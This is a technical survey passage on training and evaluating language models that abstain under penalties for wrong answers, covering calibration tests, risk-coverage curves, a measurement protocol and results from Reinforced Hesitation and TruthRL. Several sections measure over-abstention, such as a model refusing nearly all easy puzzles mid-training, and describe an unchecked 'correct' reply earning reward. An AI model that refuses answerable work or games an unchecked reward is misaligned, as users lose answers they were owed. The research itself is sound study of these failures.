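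The most direct way to measure a question's difficulty for a model is to sample many responses. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a model's expected accuracy on a question, $p$, as the share of correct responses it would give over infinitely many samples. A single response is a poor estimate of $p$. When they took one answer from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to each of a set of trivia questions, the questions it got wrong had expected accuracies across the whole range from 0 to 1.

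With $n$ independent samples, the standard error of the estimated success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p$ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.125 with 16 samples and 0.05 with the 100 samples that Yang and colleagues used. With 16 samples, a problem that the model solves half the time can easily appear to have a success rate of 0.38 or 0.63.

The number of samples needed depends on how close $p$ is to the threshold $t$. Placing a problem on the correct side with a margin of two standard errors takes about $4t(1-t)/d^2$ samples, where $d$ is the distance from $p$ to $t$. At λ = 1, a distance of 0.1 requires 100 samples. At λ = 20, smaller distances matter, and a distance of 0.02 requires about 450. Sixteen samples are nearly useless there, because the estimate exceeds the 0.952 threshold only if all 16 are correct. For a problem with a true success rate of 0.98, the estimate would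 fall below the threshold 28% of the time.

### Which model supplies the success rate

The decision rule depends on the trained model's own chance of solving a problem, but when the model abstains, there is no answer to grade. Every way of estimating that chance without those answers has some bias.

The simplest estimate uses only the attempts the trained model does make. In Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *TIAR*, a training method for abstention, the estimate for each group of samples is

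$$\hat p = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{wrong}}.$$

This estimate works when the model attempts most problems. It is undefined when the model abstains on every sample, and it can be far too high when the model answers only if its reasoning has gone well. If the model abstains on 14 of 16 samples and answers the other two correctly, the estimate is 1.

Another option is to tell the trained model that it must answer. Moon did this to get what the paper calls a belief answer, but had to check for drift because a model's answer sometimes changed with the prompt. A model that has learned to stop early on hard problems may also stop early when told to answer, and its forced guesses would then understate what it could do.

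Measuring the success rate $p$ on the model before training takes the least work, and it is the only option before a run begins. Bottman and Oblomkov did this to predict how runs would end, and got 0.701 for a small model on grade-school mathematics. But success rates change during training. On one of their logic tasks, a training phase that rewarded only verified answers raised $p$ from 0.77 to 0.86. Formatting can matter even more. Before Mohamadi and colleagues applied any penalty to their medical model, 30 steps of ordinary training raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 48.0%, almost entirely because it stopped running out of tokens. If difficulty is measured on the original model, many answers that are sensible for the trained model would therefore look reckless.

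The best reference model is usually one trained with λ = 0 from the same starting point, on the same data, and for the same number of steps. It has had the same training in the subject and the format, and it almost always answers. Comparing against it also shows how many answers are lost because of the penalty, which is usually what a trainer wants to know.

Comparison with the reference model can overstate over-abstention. A model trained at λ = 10 attempts fewer hard problems, so it may never learn to solve some that the reference model can, and it is then right to abstain on them. Comparing the reference model's success rate with the trained model's when it is forced to answer gives some idea of how much skill has been lost. Differences in training length can also affect the comparison. Mohamadi and colleagues chose each MATH checkpoint by its validation reward, so their λ = 0 model comes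 from step 110 and their λ = 5 model from step 150.

### Four tests of calibrated abstention

Calibrated abstention means abstaining where the chance of being correct is below the threshold and answering elsewhere. Researchers have tested for it in four ways, which provide evidence of very different strength. The weakest test is whether abstention rises with difficulty, which rules out little beyond a model that abstains at the same rate on everything. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gives models conflicting evidence from up to three input channels. Every model abstained more as the amount of conflict increased, but the models abstained too often when one channel still gave the answer. When all the evidence conflicted, people abstained about 98% of the time and no model exceeded 82%. A well-calibrated model can also fail this test if the problems labeled "hard" are no harder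 for that model, because its abstention rate won't rise between the two groups.

A more demanding test compares conditional accuracy with the threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, derive an identity that makes the connection exact. On the scale used here, where a correct answer earns 1, it reads

$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\times\text{coverage}\times(\text{conditional accuracy}-t).$$

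A model therefore scores higher than one that never answers if and only if its conditional accuracy exceeds the threshold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes reporting this comparison over a range of thresholds, so that readers can see how heavily errors must be penalized before a model is no longer worth consulting. Models that answer recklessly fail this test, but a strong model can pass it without abstaining. For example, a model that answers every problem and gets 88% right exceeds the threshold at λ = 5.

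Mohamadi and colleagues also examined the abstentions themselves, which neither of these tests does. They took the problems on which a model abstained in at least half of its 16 samples and checked how often their reference model (λ = 0) solved them. If the abstentions were random, this rate would match the reference model's rate on the whole set. A much lower rate means that the model tends to abstain on problems a similar model fails. Because the rate is an average, a group of abstained problems with a mean success rate of 30% can still include some that the reference model solves every time.

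The strongest test requires the model to answer every problem with $p$ above $t$ and abstain on every problem with $p$ below $t$. If the reference model's success rates also hold for the trained model, passing this test guarantees that conditional accuracy exceeds $t$ and that the trained model abstains only on problems the reference model tends to fail. It doesn't guarantee that abstention rises with a fixed label, for the reason given above.

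If a model can be run at several thresholds, its consistency can be checked without knowing any success rates. A model that declines a problem at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a stricter one. In Moon's experiments with stated thresholds, models broke this rule at least once on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the model. Passing is necessary for following a threshold but not sufficient, since a model that never answers also passes.

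### An easy set and a hard set

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the results of these tests can differ. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and answering a problem earns $2p-1$ on average. The easy set has 90 problems that the model solves 95% of the time and 10 that it solves 20% of the time. The hard set has 40 problems that it solves 80% of the time and 60 that it solves 10% of the time.

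The ideal policy abstains on the 10 bad problems in the easy set and the 60 in the hard set, for abstention rates of 10% and 60%. On the hard set it earns 0.6 on each of the other 40 problems and nothing on the 60 it skips, which averages +0.24 per problem. Answering every hard problem averages −0.24. A model that abstains on a random 60% of the hard set has the same abstention rate as the ideal policy but averages 0.4 × (−0.24) = −0.096, which is worse than never answering, which scores 0.

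The table compares four policies. The random policy abstains on 10% of the easy set and 60% of the hard set, regardless of the individual problem. The figures cover all 200 problems, except those in the hard-set column.

| Policy | Abstention, easy and hard | Conditional accuracy | Success rate on abstained problems | Problems on the wrong side | Score, hard set | Score, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
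| Answer everything | 0%, 0% | 63% | none abstained | 70 | −0.24 | 0.255 |
| Random within each set | 10%, 60% | 72% | 45% | 66 | −0.096 | 0.290 |
| Abstain on the whole hard set | 0%, 100% | 88% | 38% | 50 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Ideal | 10%, 60% | 90% | 11% | 0 | +0.24 | 0.525 |

Within each set, the random policy abstains at random, and it makes the wrong choice between answering and abstaining on a third of the problems. It still does surprisingly well on the weaker tests. Its abstention rises with difficulty by exactly the right amount, and its conditional accuracy of 72% is well above the threshold. The problems it abstains on also look well chosen, because their success rate is 45%, against 63% for all problems.

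Running the tests separately within each set reveals this. On the hard set alone, the random policy's conditional accuracy is 38%, which is below the threshold. The problems it abstains on have the same 38% success rate as the whole set. A researcher who has difficulty labels should therefore repeat the comparison with the reference model within each difficulty level.

A steeper rise in abstention isn't better either. Abstaining on the whole hard set produces the largest gap in abstention between the two sets, and it is the best policy for a model that knows only the label. It scores 0.375, which is 0.12 more than answering everything, but recognizing individual problems would add another 0.15.

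### Calibration of a stated confidence

Many papers call a model "calibrated" if the probabilities it states with its answers match how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. All four tests above concern what the model does, and a model can have either property without the other. It could state accurate probabilities and still answer every problem, or abstain on exactly the right problems while claiming to be 99% sure of each answer it gives.

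Accurate probabilities can also be too coarse to help. In the worked example, a model that assigns 88% to every easy problem and 38% to every hard one is almost perfectly calibrated. Applying the threshold to these probabilities gives the policy that abstains on the whole hard set, which scores 0.375. The probabilities are correct on average, but within each set they don't separate the problems the model can solve from those it can't.

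Mohamadi and colleagues describe when a confidence threshold and trained abstention should agree. The model's way of producing answers must be fixed, its stated confidence must equal its true chance of being correct, and the threshold must be λ/(1+λ). Training rarely meets all these conditions, so the two approaches may differ in practice.

Confidence in a response also differs from confidence in a problem. Yang and colleagues measure both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and its target. For a response, the target is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. For a problem, the target is $p$, the model's probability of solving it. They prove that the expected Brier score for responses equals the one for problems plus the average of $p(1-p)$. A model that assigns 50% confidence to a problem it solves half the time has an error of 0 when scored on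 the problem and 0.25 when scored on its responses.

A reasoning model decides whether to abstain after it has done some work, so it may have information that $p$ doesn't capture. Suppose it solves a problem in half of its attempts, and checking reveals which attempts failed. At λ = 1, it can answer when an attempt succeeds and abstain when it fails, for an average score of 0.5. The rule based on $p$ alone earns 0 on that problem whether it answers or abstains. The "ideal" policy in the table is therefore ideal only among policies that make one decision per problem. Abstaining on only some attempts at a problem near the threshold can be a sign of good checking.

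### Measuring errors in both directions

The two ways of getting a decision wrong need separate measures, because a model can reduce either one simply by abstaining more or less often. Let $p_i$ be the reference model's success rate on problem $i$, and $a_i$ the share of the trained model's samples on it that are abstentions. Over-abstention is the average abstention rate on the problems worth answering, and missed abstention is the average answer rate on the others:

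$$\text{over-abstention} = \frac{\sum_{p_i>t} a_i}{\#\{i: p_i>t\}}, \qquad \text{missed abstention} = \frac{\sum_{p_i<t}(1-a_i)}{\#\{i: p_i<t\}}.$$

The random policy has an over-abstention rate of 60% on the hard set and a missed-abstention rate of 40%.

Some papers use a single response to decide which problems a model could have solved. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts an abstention as unnecessary only if the same model answered the question correctly in a baseline condition. This avoids penalizing a model for abstaining on questions it can't answer, but a problem with $p$ = 0.3 will count as "known" three times in ten. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) adds abstentions on correct answers to failures to abstain on wrong ones. If both count equally, that sum fits λ = 1, where losing a correct answer lowers the score as much as giving a wrong one.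 At other values of λ, the two errors should be weighted differently.

Weighting each mistake by its cost solves this. Write $v_i = (1+\lambda)(p_i-t)$ for the average reward for answering problem $i$. With $N$ problems, the ideal policy scores

$$S^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(0, v_i),$$

and the trained model's decisions are worth

$$S_{\text{dec}} = S^* - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p_i>t} a_i v_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p_i<t}(1-a_i)\,|v_i|.$$

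The two sums measure the losses from over-abstention and from missed abstention. For the random policy on the hard set they are 0.144 and 0.192, and 0.24 − 0.144 − 0.192 gives −0.096 again. A problem just below the threshold adds almost nothing to either sum, as it should, whereas a plain count would give it the same weight as a problem the model never solves.

$S_{\text{dec}}$ scores the trained model's decisions to answer or abstain as if its answers were as good as the reference model's. The trained model's actual score, the share of correct answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones, may be higher or lower. A higher actual score suggests that the model is better at solving the problems or that it answers mainly when an attempt has gone well, while a lower one suggests that it has lost skill. Moon similarly reports one score for the replies a model gives and another that keeps the answers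 fixed and varies only the decisions.

If the same samples determine which problems to answer and how much each is worth, lucky runs inflate the estimate of $S^*$. For example, a problem with $p$ = 0.5 is worth exactly 0 at λ = 1, but its estimated contribution with 16 samples averages 0.098. Using separate samples for the two purposes removes this bias.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve describes how errors grow as a system answers more. Sort the problems from the most confident to the least, using any score that ranks them, and answer only the first $k$ of $n$. The coverage is $k/n$. The selective risk is the share of those $k$ answers that are wrong:

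$$\text{risk}(k) = \frac{\text{wrong answers among the first } k}{k}.$$

The curve plots risk against coverage for every $k$. On the hard set above, a perfect ranking by $p$ has a risk of 20% at 40% coverage, rising to 62% when the model answers everything. A random ranking has an expected risk of 62% at every coverage level.

A model trained at a single λ gives one point on this plot. A researcher can get a curve by training several models at different penalties, but those models may differ in skill as well as caution, so the curve describes a choice among models. Ranking the problems by how often one model abstains on them gives a different curve, which describes how well that model ranks problems.

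The score equals coverage minus (1+λ) times the share of all problems answered wrongly. Increasing coverage therefore raises the expected score until the next problem's chance of error reaches 1/(1+λ). This is the best point for a given λ, and it matches the threshold rule.

Papers often reduce the whole curve to the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this area as the average risk over evenly spaced coverages, so a lower area is better. It depends heavily on the most confident answers, however. With 100 problems, an error in first place adds about 520 times as much to the area as an error in last place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of errors by all $n$ problems instead of by $k$, which reduces that ratio to 100. The resulting area has a convenient formula:

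$$(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

Here acc is the accuracy when the model answers everything, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The formula separates skill at solving problems from skill at ranking answers. Either area averages over all coverages, including many that nobody would use at a given penalty λ, so it can't replace the score at that λ.

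### A measurement protocol

The steps below test a model trained at one value of λ on problems that all have answers. The sample sizes suit λ = 1 and need to be larger for higher penalties.

1. **Fix the rules.** Choose λ, the prompt, the token limit and the sampling temperature, and use the same ones for every model. Count only a fixed phrase as an abstention, and count malformed or empty replies as wrong. In Moon's experiments without a set reply format, a grading model treated 7.7% of replies as abstentions although they didn't begin by declaring one, so this choice can change the results.

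2. **Collect held-out problems at several levels of a fixed label.** Prefer problems from many sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) took 100 grade-school problems generated from templates and measured how much accuracy varied from one draw to the next. The standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.24 with 10, because variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together.

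3. **Train the reference model.** Use λ = 0 with the same starting model, data and number of steps, and confirm that it answers nearly everything. If that is too expensive, use the model from before the penalty was introduced, after any training in the answer format, and say so.

4. **Estimate $p$ from the reference model.** Draw 16 samples per problem. At λ = 1, problems with at most 2 or at least 14 correct are clear enough, since a problem at $p$ = 0.5 lands in those ranges only 0.4% of the time. For the rest, draw 100 new samples. Treat a problem as undecided if it is within two standard errors of the threshold, which means between 40 and 60 correct out of 100, and report how many there are.

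5. **Sample the trained model.** Sixteen samples per problem are enough for average rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Also draw some answers with abstention forbidden, to check for lost skill.

6. **Apply the four tests in order.** Report abstention at each level, conditional accuracy against the threshold, the reference model's success rate on the abstained problems, and the over-abstention and missed-abstention rates. Repeat the last three within each level.

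7. **Compare scores.** Set the trained model's score beside those for answering everything, never answering, abstaining at random at the same rate within each level, and following the best rule based on the label alone. Then compute $S^*$, using half of the reference samples to decide which problems to answer and the other half to value them. Swap the halves and average the two results.

8. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Train with at least three random seeds, and resample whole problems, or whole templates where problems share one. Terven and colleagues resampled questions and seeds together 10,000 times, and cautioned that three seeds still say little about how much training runs vary.

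## Training with the penalty, step by step

Mohamadi and colleagues call their training procedure Reinforced Hesitation. It is ordinary RLVR, except that the prompt allows the model to answer "I don't know" and a wrong answer loses λ points. They applied it to Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, and then to competition mathematics and medical exam questions. Each value of λ requires a separate training run.

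### Prompt and warm-up

GRPO can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains during training, so the prompt has to elicit some abstentions. If a model abstains in one response per thousand, a batch of 256 problems with eight responses each will contain an abstention on only about two problems. The puzzle prompt tells the model that it must reply "I don't know" if it isn't confident, if the puzzle seems too complex or contradictory, or if it can't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. This prompt is the same at every penalty and doesn't mention points. The medical prompt lists "I don't know" as option E, after the four possible answers, and states the scoring rule, including that run's penalty.

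A model that hasn't learned the answer format loses points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of the subject. The 30-step warm-up on the medical questions therefore used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response the checker couldn't parse. The warm-up raised the share of parseable responses from 57.7% to 97.7%, and all five medical models started from that checkpoint. The puzzle runs began with the penalty in place, when about 40% of responses still ran past the token limit.

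### From a response to a reward

The model samples eight responses to each problem at temperature 1. A program then extracts the final answer from each response, using answer tags for the puzzles and a box for the medical questions. It assigns each response one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | On a medical question | Reward | At λ = 1 | At λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
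| Abstained | E, or "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Any other letter | −λ | −1 | −10 |
| Malformed | No readable letter | −1.5λ | −1.5 | −15 |

A malformed response loses λ, the same as a wrong answer, plus a format penalty of 0.5λ. On the puzzles, a response is malformed if it lacks the tags, leaves out one of the characters or runs past the token limit.

The format penalty grows with λ so that a malformed answer still loses noticeably more than a wrong one when λ is large. At λ = 20, a wrong answer loses 20 points and a malformed one loses 30. If the format penalty were fixed at half a point, the malformed answer would lose only 20.5, and the model would have little reason to finish its answer properly. At λ = 0, the formula gives no format penalty, which may be why the MATH model trained at λ = 0 had the most malformed responses, 1.59%, while none of the others exceeded 0.21%.

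A side effect is that running out of tokens becomes very expensive. If a model's attempts at a problem are correct with probability $c$, wrong with probability $w$ and malformed with probability $m$, an attempt earns on average

$$c - \lambda w - 1.5\lambda m.$$

Even if every finished answer is correct, attempting a puzzle earns a positive reward on average only when $m$ is below $1/(1+1.5\lambda)$, which is 40% at λ = 1 and about 6% at λ = 10. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B ran past the limit on 25% of its responses to easy puzzles and 90% of those to hard ones. At λ = 10, an attempt at an easy puzzle would therefore have lost at least 3 points on average, so early in the run the model earned more by abstaining, even on puzzles it could have solved with more tokens. This makes the token limit a possible confounder in the abstention that follows.

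Within 100 training steps, fewer than 1% of responses exceeded the length limit, and average length fell from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,200 and 2,200, depending on the penalty.

### The update and the settings

The update uses the advantages computed earlier, without dividing by the standard deviation. On the puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, the usual term that keeps a model close to its starting point. When they changed the penalty for wrong answers, they kept every setting except the reward the same.

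| Setting | Knights and Knaves | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B after the warm-up |
| Training problems | 80,000 | 25,600 |
| Penalties λ | 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| Problems per step | 256 | 256 |
| Responses per problem | 8 | 8 |
| Token limit per response | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Steps | 312 | 150 |
| Hardware | 4 H100 GPUs | 8 RTX 6000 Ada GPUs |

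Two thirds of the puzzles are easy and one third are hard. The researchers chose this mixture to include enough hard puzzles while keeping the training signal stable.

The medical runs took between 21.5 and 33 GPU-hours each, or roughly three to four hours on the eight GPUs. All five runs together took 138 GPU-hours, and the shared warm-up took another 11.5. These figures exclude periodic validation and saving checkpoints. This is little enough compute that someone training a small model can try several penalties and more than one random seed.

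For mathematics, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on levels 4 and 5 of MATH with penalties (λ) of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, calculated with that run's λ from responses at temperature 0. Choosing by plain accuracy would favour a checkpoint that guesses more. For the main results, they sampled 16 responses per problem from the chosen checkpoint on the same validation problems, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high. A separate test set would avoid this. For the medical models, they used step 150 of every run. Fixing the step avoids favouring a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but some runs may not have stabilised by then.

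### A temporary spike in abstention

The puzzle models rarely abstained at first. Abstention increased rapidly once malformed responses had almost disappeared, and at λ = 10 it overshot. Around step 80, the λ = 10 model was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles and the average reward had dropped sharply. By step 300, it was abstaining on about 10% of easy puzzles but still on more than 95% of hard ones, and the average reward had recovered to 0.58. The MATH run at λ = 10 also went through an unstable period of high abstention, while the runs at lower penalties changed more smoothly.

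Anyone who stopped the puzzle run at step 80 would have had a model that answered almost nothing, and might have concluded that a penalty of 10 was too high. The model could recover because some of its sampled responses still contained answers. A batch has about 1,365 responses to easy puzzles, so an abstention rate of 97% leaves about 41 answers per step. If a group has one correct answer and seven abstentions, the answer gets an advantage of +0.875 and each abstention gets −0.125. If the one answer is wrong, it gets −8.75 and each abstention gets +1.25. One wrong answer therefore cancels ten correct ones, so the model returns to answering only if more than 91% of the remaining answers are correct, which is the threshold for λ = 10.

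Mohamadi and colleagues regard the recovery as evidence that the model was learning when to answer and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why abstention spread to easy puzzles. The model may have been right on fewer than 91% of them at that stage, which would have made abstaining the better choice. Training on the hard puzzles may also have made "I don't know" more likely on all puzzles.

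Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar spillover in a different task, where a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The reply "correct" earns a fixed reward without being checked, much like "I don't know". The reply "buggy" earns a larger reward only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. When they trained on a mixture of correct and buggy functions, the model recognized only 26% of the buggy ones at step 10, compared with 92% when they trained on buggy functions alone. Training on the correct functions had evidently made the model more likely to answer "correct" on all functions. Such an effect fades as the model's verdicts on the correct functions become unanimous.

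Hard puzzles could have the same effect on easy ones until the model abstains on nearly all of them. Training a λ = 10 model on easy puzzles alone would test this but would be a poor way to avoid the spike. The model trained only on buggy functions was calling every correct function buggy by step 30, although it had recognized 80% of the correct ones before training. Both results come from single runs.

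Abstention does not always fall after it peaks. The medical model trained at λ = 10 was still abstaining on 99.6% of questions at step 150. The early part of a run may not show whether it will recover. On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained two copies of a model with the same reward and different random seeds, just below the point where attempting a checked answer is worthwhile on average. Through step 30, the copies matched in how often they attempted such answers and how often their attempts were valid. Only the copy that had first fallen further recovered.

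### Which curves to log

Average reward and overall abstention aren't enough to judge a run at its peak. A model that abstains on everything has an average reward of 0, whether it is about to recover or not. These curves are more useful:

- The shares of correct, wrong, abstained and malformed responses, plotted separately for each difficulty label. A 40% abstention rate could mean sensible caution on hard problems or indiscriminate caution on all of them.
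- The number of answers still appearing in the training samples on easy problems, and the share of them that are correct, with a line at λ/(1+λ). If answers keep appearing and their accuracy is above the line, the updates on those problems favour answering.
- The share of groups that contain both answers and abstentions. When it reaches zero, training can no longer shift the balance between the two directly.
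- Response length and the share of responses that run past the token limit, with answers and abstentions plotted separately. Average length falls when a model reasons more briefly, but also when it gives up sooner.
- Validation reward at the training penalty, for choosing the checkpoint.

The first three should come from the training samples. Validation at temperature 0 can show complete abstention while training still has answers to learn from, because a problem that the model would answer in one sample out of ten is usually recorded as an abstention. A run is worth continuing while the model still answers easy problems and the accuracy of those answers is above the threshold or rising towards it. Once the model has stopped answering, more steps at the same penalty are unlikely to bring the answers back.

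### TruthRL, the same reward at λ = 1

Two months before Reinforced Hesitation appeared, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Reinforced Hesitation's reward at λ = 1, but applied to factual questions. The questions came from CRAG, which provides up to 50 web pages for each, and a larger language model judged the answers. Training used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so the point at which training begins to favour abstention may differ somewhat from 0.5.

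Their training used eight H100 GPUs, batches of 64 examples and a limit of 2,048 generated tokens. The table gives their results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, with the web pages supplied. The last two columns give each model's score at penalties of 1 and 3, in points per hundred questions.

| Training | Equivalent λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
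|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| Abstaining earns 0 (TruthRL) | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Training with TruthRL produced 3.7 points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than rewarding only correct answers did. Random abstention would have removed more correct answers than wrong ones, so the model was abstaining selectively. Averaged across all four test sets, correct answers fell further, from 52.2% to 44.4%, and wrong ones fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the model abstained on 84.5% of questions and got the rest wrong, while the models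 trained only for accuracy got nearly all the questions wrong.

TruthRL also raised CRAG scores for models of other sizes, from 1.9 to 27.4 for a Llama model with three billion parameters and from 29.1 to 40.0 for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining works best, which is true at λ = 1, the penalty built into their main score. At λ = 3, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining scores best, as the equivalent penalties would suggest. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for matching the training penalty to how much an error matters than for using a zero reward in general.

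They also tried labeling the training questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 responses to each question and, if none was correct, gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on it. This lowered the CRAG score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training.

Pan and colleagues tested an abstention reward that changes with the model's accuracy. They set it to $1-2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of a group's attempted answers that are correct. On hard questions this raises the group's average reward, which reduces the advantage of a correct answer. For example, a group with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions has $\hat p$ = 0.2, so each abstention earns 0.6 instead of 0. The average rises from −0.375 to −0.15, and the advantage of the correct answer falls from 1.375 to 1.15 (before any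 division by the standard deviation). In their test, this did about as well as TruthRL's fixed reward, which is simpler. Accuracy was 0.76 points lower, and their measure of abstention quality was only 0.15 higher.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reimplements TruthRL as a baseline and gives −1 to every response except a valid correct answer or a valid abstention. A malformed response therefore loses no more than a wrong answer, unlike in Reinforced Hesitation.

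Sampling new responses throughout training seems to matter a lot. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. DPO scored 6.8 on CRAG. When they rebuilt the pairs from the latest model after each round, the score reached 28.0 in the third round, then fell to 19.0 in the fourth. Fixed pairs, like fixed labels, become outdated because they reflect what an earlier version of the model could answer.

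The choice of checker made an even larger difference. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on nearly everything. It answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and scored −3.6, so it got none right. One of their examples suggests why. The question asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and the reference answer is a full sentence explaining that she never has. The judging model accepts "0", but a program that compares the text would reject it. Under a penalty, a checker that often rejects correct answers makes abstaining earn a higher reward than answering, even on questions the model answers correctly.

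## How abstention rises with difficulty in trained models

Most models trained with a penalty for wrong answers abstain more on hard problems than on easy ones. To measure difficulty, some researchers label each problem in advance, and others only compare an easier test set with a harder one.

Checking whether abstention rises with difficulty is the weakest of the four tests of calibrated abstention. The threshold test, which compares accuracy on the questions a model answers with λ/(1+λ), is more demanding, but it is informative mainly where a model that answers every question would fail it.

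### Logic puzzles

One third of the Knights and Knaves puzzles are labeled "hard" based on the logical structure of their statements. Mohamadi and colleagues report that at moderate penalties the models abstained on roughly 5–15% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. The model trained at λ = 0 abstained on almost no puzzles of either kind, although its prompt also offered "I don't know", so the rise comes from the penalty and not the prompt. At λ = 20 the model abstained on every puzzle, regardless of difficulty.

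On one hard puzzle with five inhabitants, for example, the λ = 0 model answered correctly in 40.6% of attempts and wrongly in 48.4%. The λ = 1 model abstained in 70.3% of attempts and answered wrongly in 7.8%, and the λ = 5 model abstained every time. Abstaining is the better choice on this puzzle at any penalty λ of 1 or more, because the λ = 0 model's success rate is below 50%.

Many hard puzzles are worth answering. The λ = 0 model solved about 84% of all puzzles, so even if it solved every easy one, it must have solved about half of the hard ones. A high abstention rate on hard puzzles therefore doesn't show that the model abstained on the right ones. The token limit may also have contributed to the rise in abstention.

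### Which puzzle figures to use

The published abstention rates for the puzzles don't fully agree. In their introduction, Mohamadi and colleagues give rates at λ = 1 of 10% on simpler puzzles and 60% on complex ones, which implies about 27% overall. When they later query the same model repeatedly, it abstains on 19.5% of puzzles at the first attempt. The two sets of figures can't describe the same responses, because a 60% rate on the complex third of the puzzles would alone bring the overall rate to 20%. The researchers used temperature 0 for validation during training and random sampling for the repeated queries, which might explain part of the gap.

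The error rates conflict more seriously. In the main text, wrong answers are below 2% for every penalty from 1 upward, and below 1% at λ = 10. An appendix caption instead reports 10–15% wrong answers for λ = 10 and above, and near-zero abstention up to λ = 5. Another caption reports that the λ = 10 model is 90% accurate when it answers, while the main text reports more than 99%. This difference matters because the threshold at λ = 10 is 91%, which lies between the two figures.

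The main text is right about the λ = 10 model and the two captions are wrong, based on the scores the researchers calculated at other penalties. When each wrong answer loses 20 points, the model scores 0.559 per puzzle. If it were wrong on 10% of puzzles, it could score at most 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. To score 0.559, it can be wrong on at most 2.1% of puzzles, so its conditional accuracy is at least 97.9%.

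| Quantity | Figures in the paper | Safest to use |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes at λ = 0 | 82–85% correct | 84% correct, 16% wrong |
| Abstention at λ = 1, all puzzles | 19.5%, or about 27% by implication | 19.5%, with 77.5% correct and 3% wrong |
| Conditional accuracy at λ = 10 | 90%, or more than 99% | More than 99% |
| Abstention by difficulty | 5–10% or 5–15% easy, 60–95% hard | A large gap, with rough sizes only |

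With these figures, the puzzle models pass the threshold test comfortably. Their conditional accuracy is about 96% at λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, and 97% at λ = 2, where it is 67%. But the λ = 0 model, with 84% accuracy, would also pass at both penalties, and just barely at λ = 5. The result at λ = 10 is the most informative, because a model that answered everything would fail there. Mohamadi and colleagues don't report conditional accuracy for the hard puzzles alone, so it is unknown whether the models would pass on those.

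### Mathematics problems

The MATH experiment used a stronger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. The table gives averages over 16 samples per problem on 2,538 problems, with malformed answers counted as wrong. The last two columns show the score per hundred problems under that row's penalty, first for the model trained at that penalty and then for the λ = 0 model.

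| λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy | Score | Score of the λ = 0 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.48% | 11.44% | 0.08% | 88.6% | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.61% | 6.25% | 6.13% | 93.3% | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.78% | 6.05% | 8.16% | 93.4% | 73.7 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.81% | 5.23% | 12.96% | 94.0% | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.85% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 95.8% | 35.4 | −25.9 |

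Every model trained under a penalty passes the threshold test. As with the puzzles, a model that answered everything would also pass at every penalty except λ = 10. At the lower penalties, the scores are more informative than the test, and each trained model scores higher than the λ = 0 model under the penalty it was trained with.

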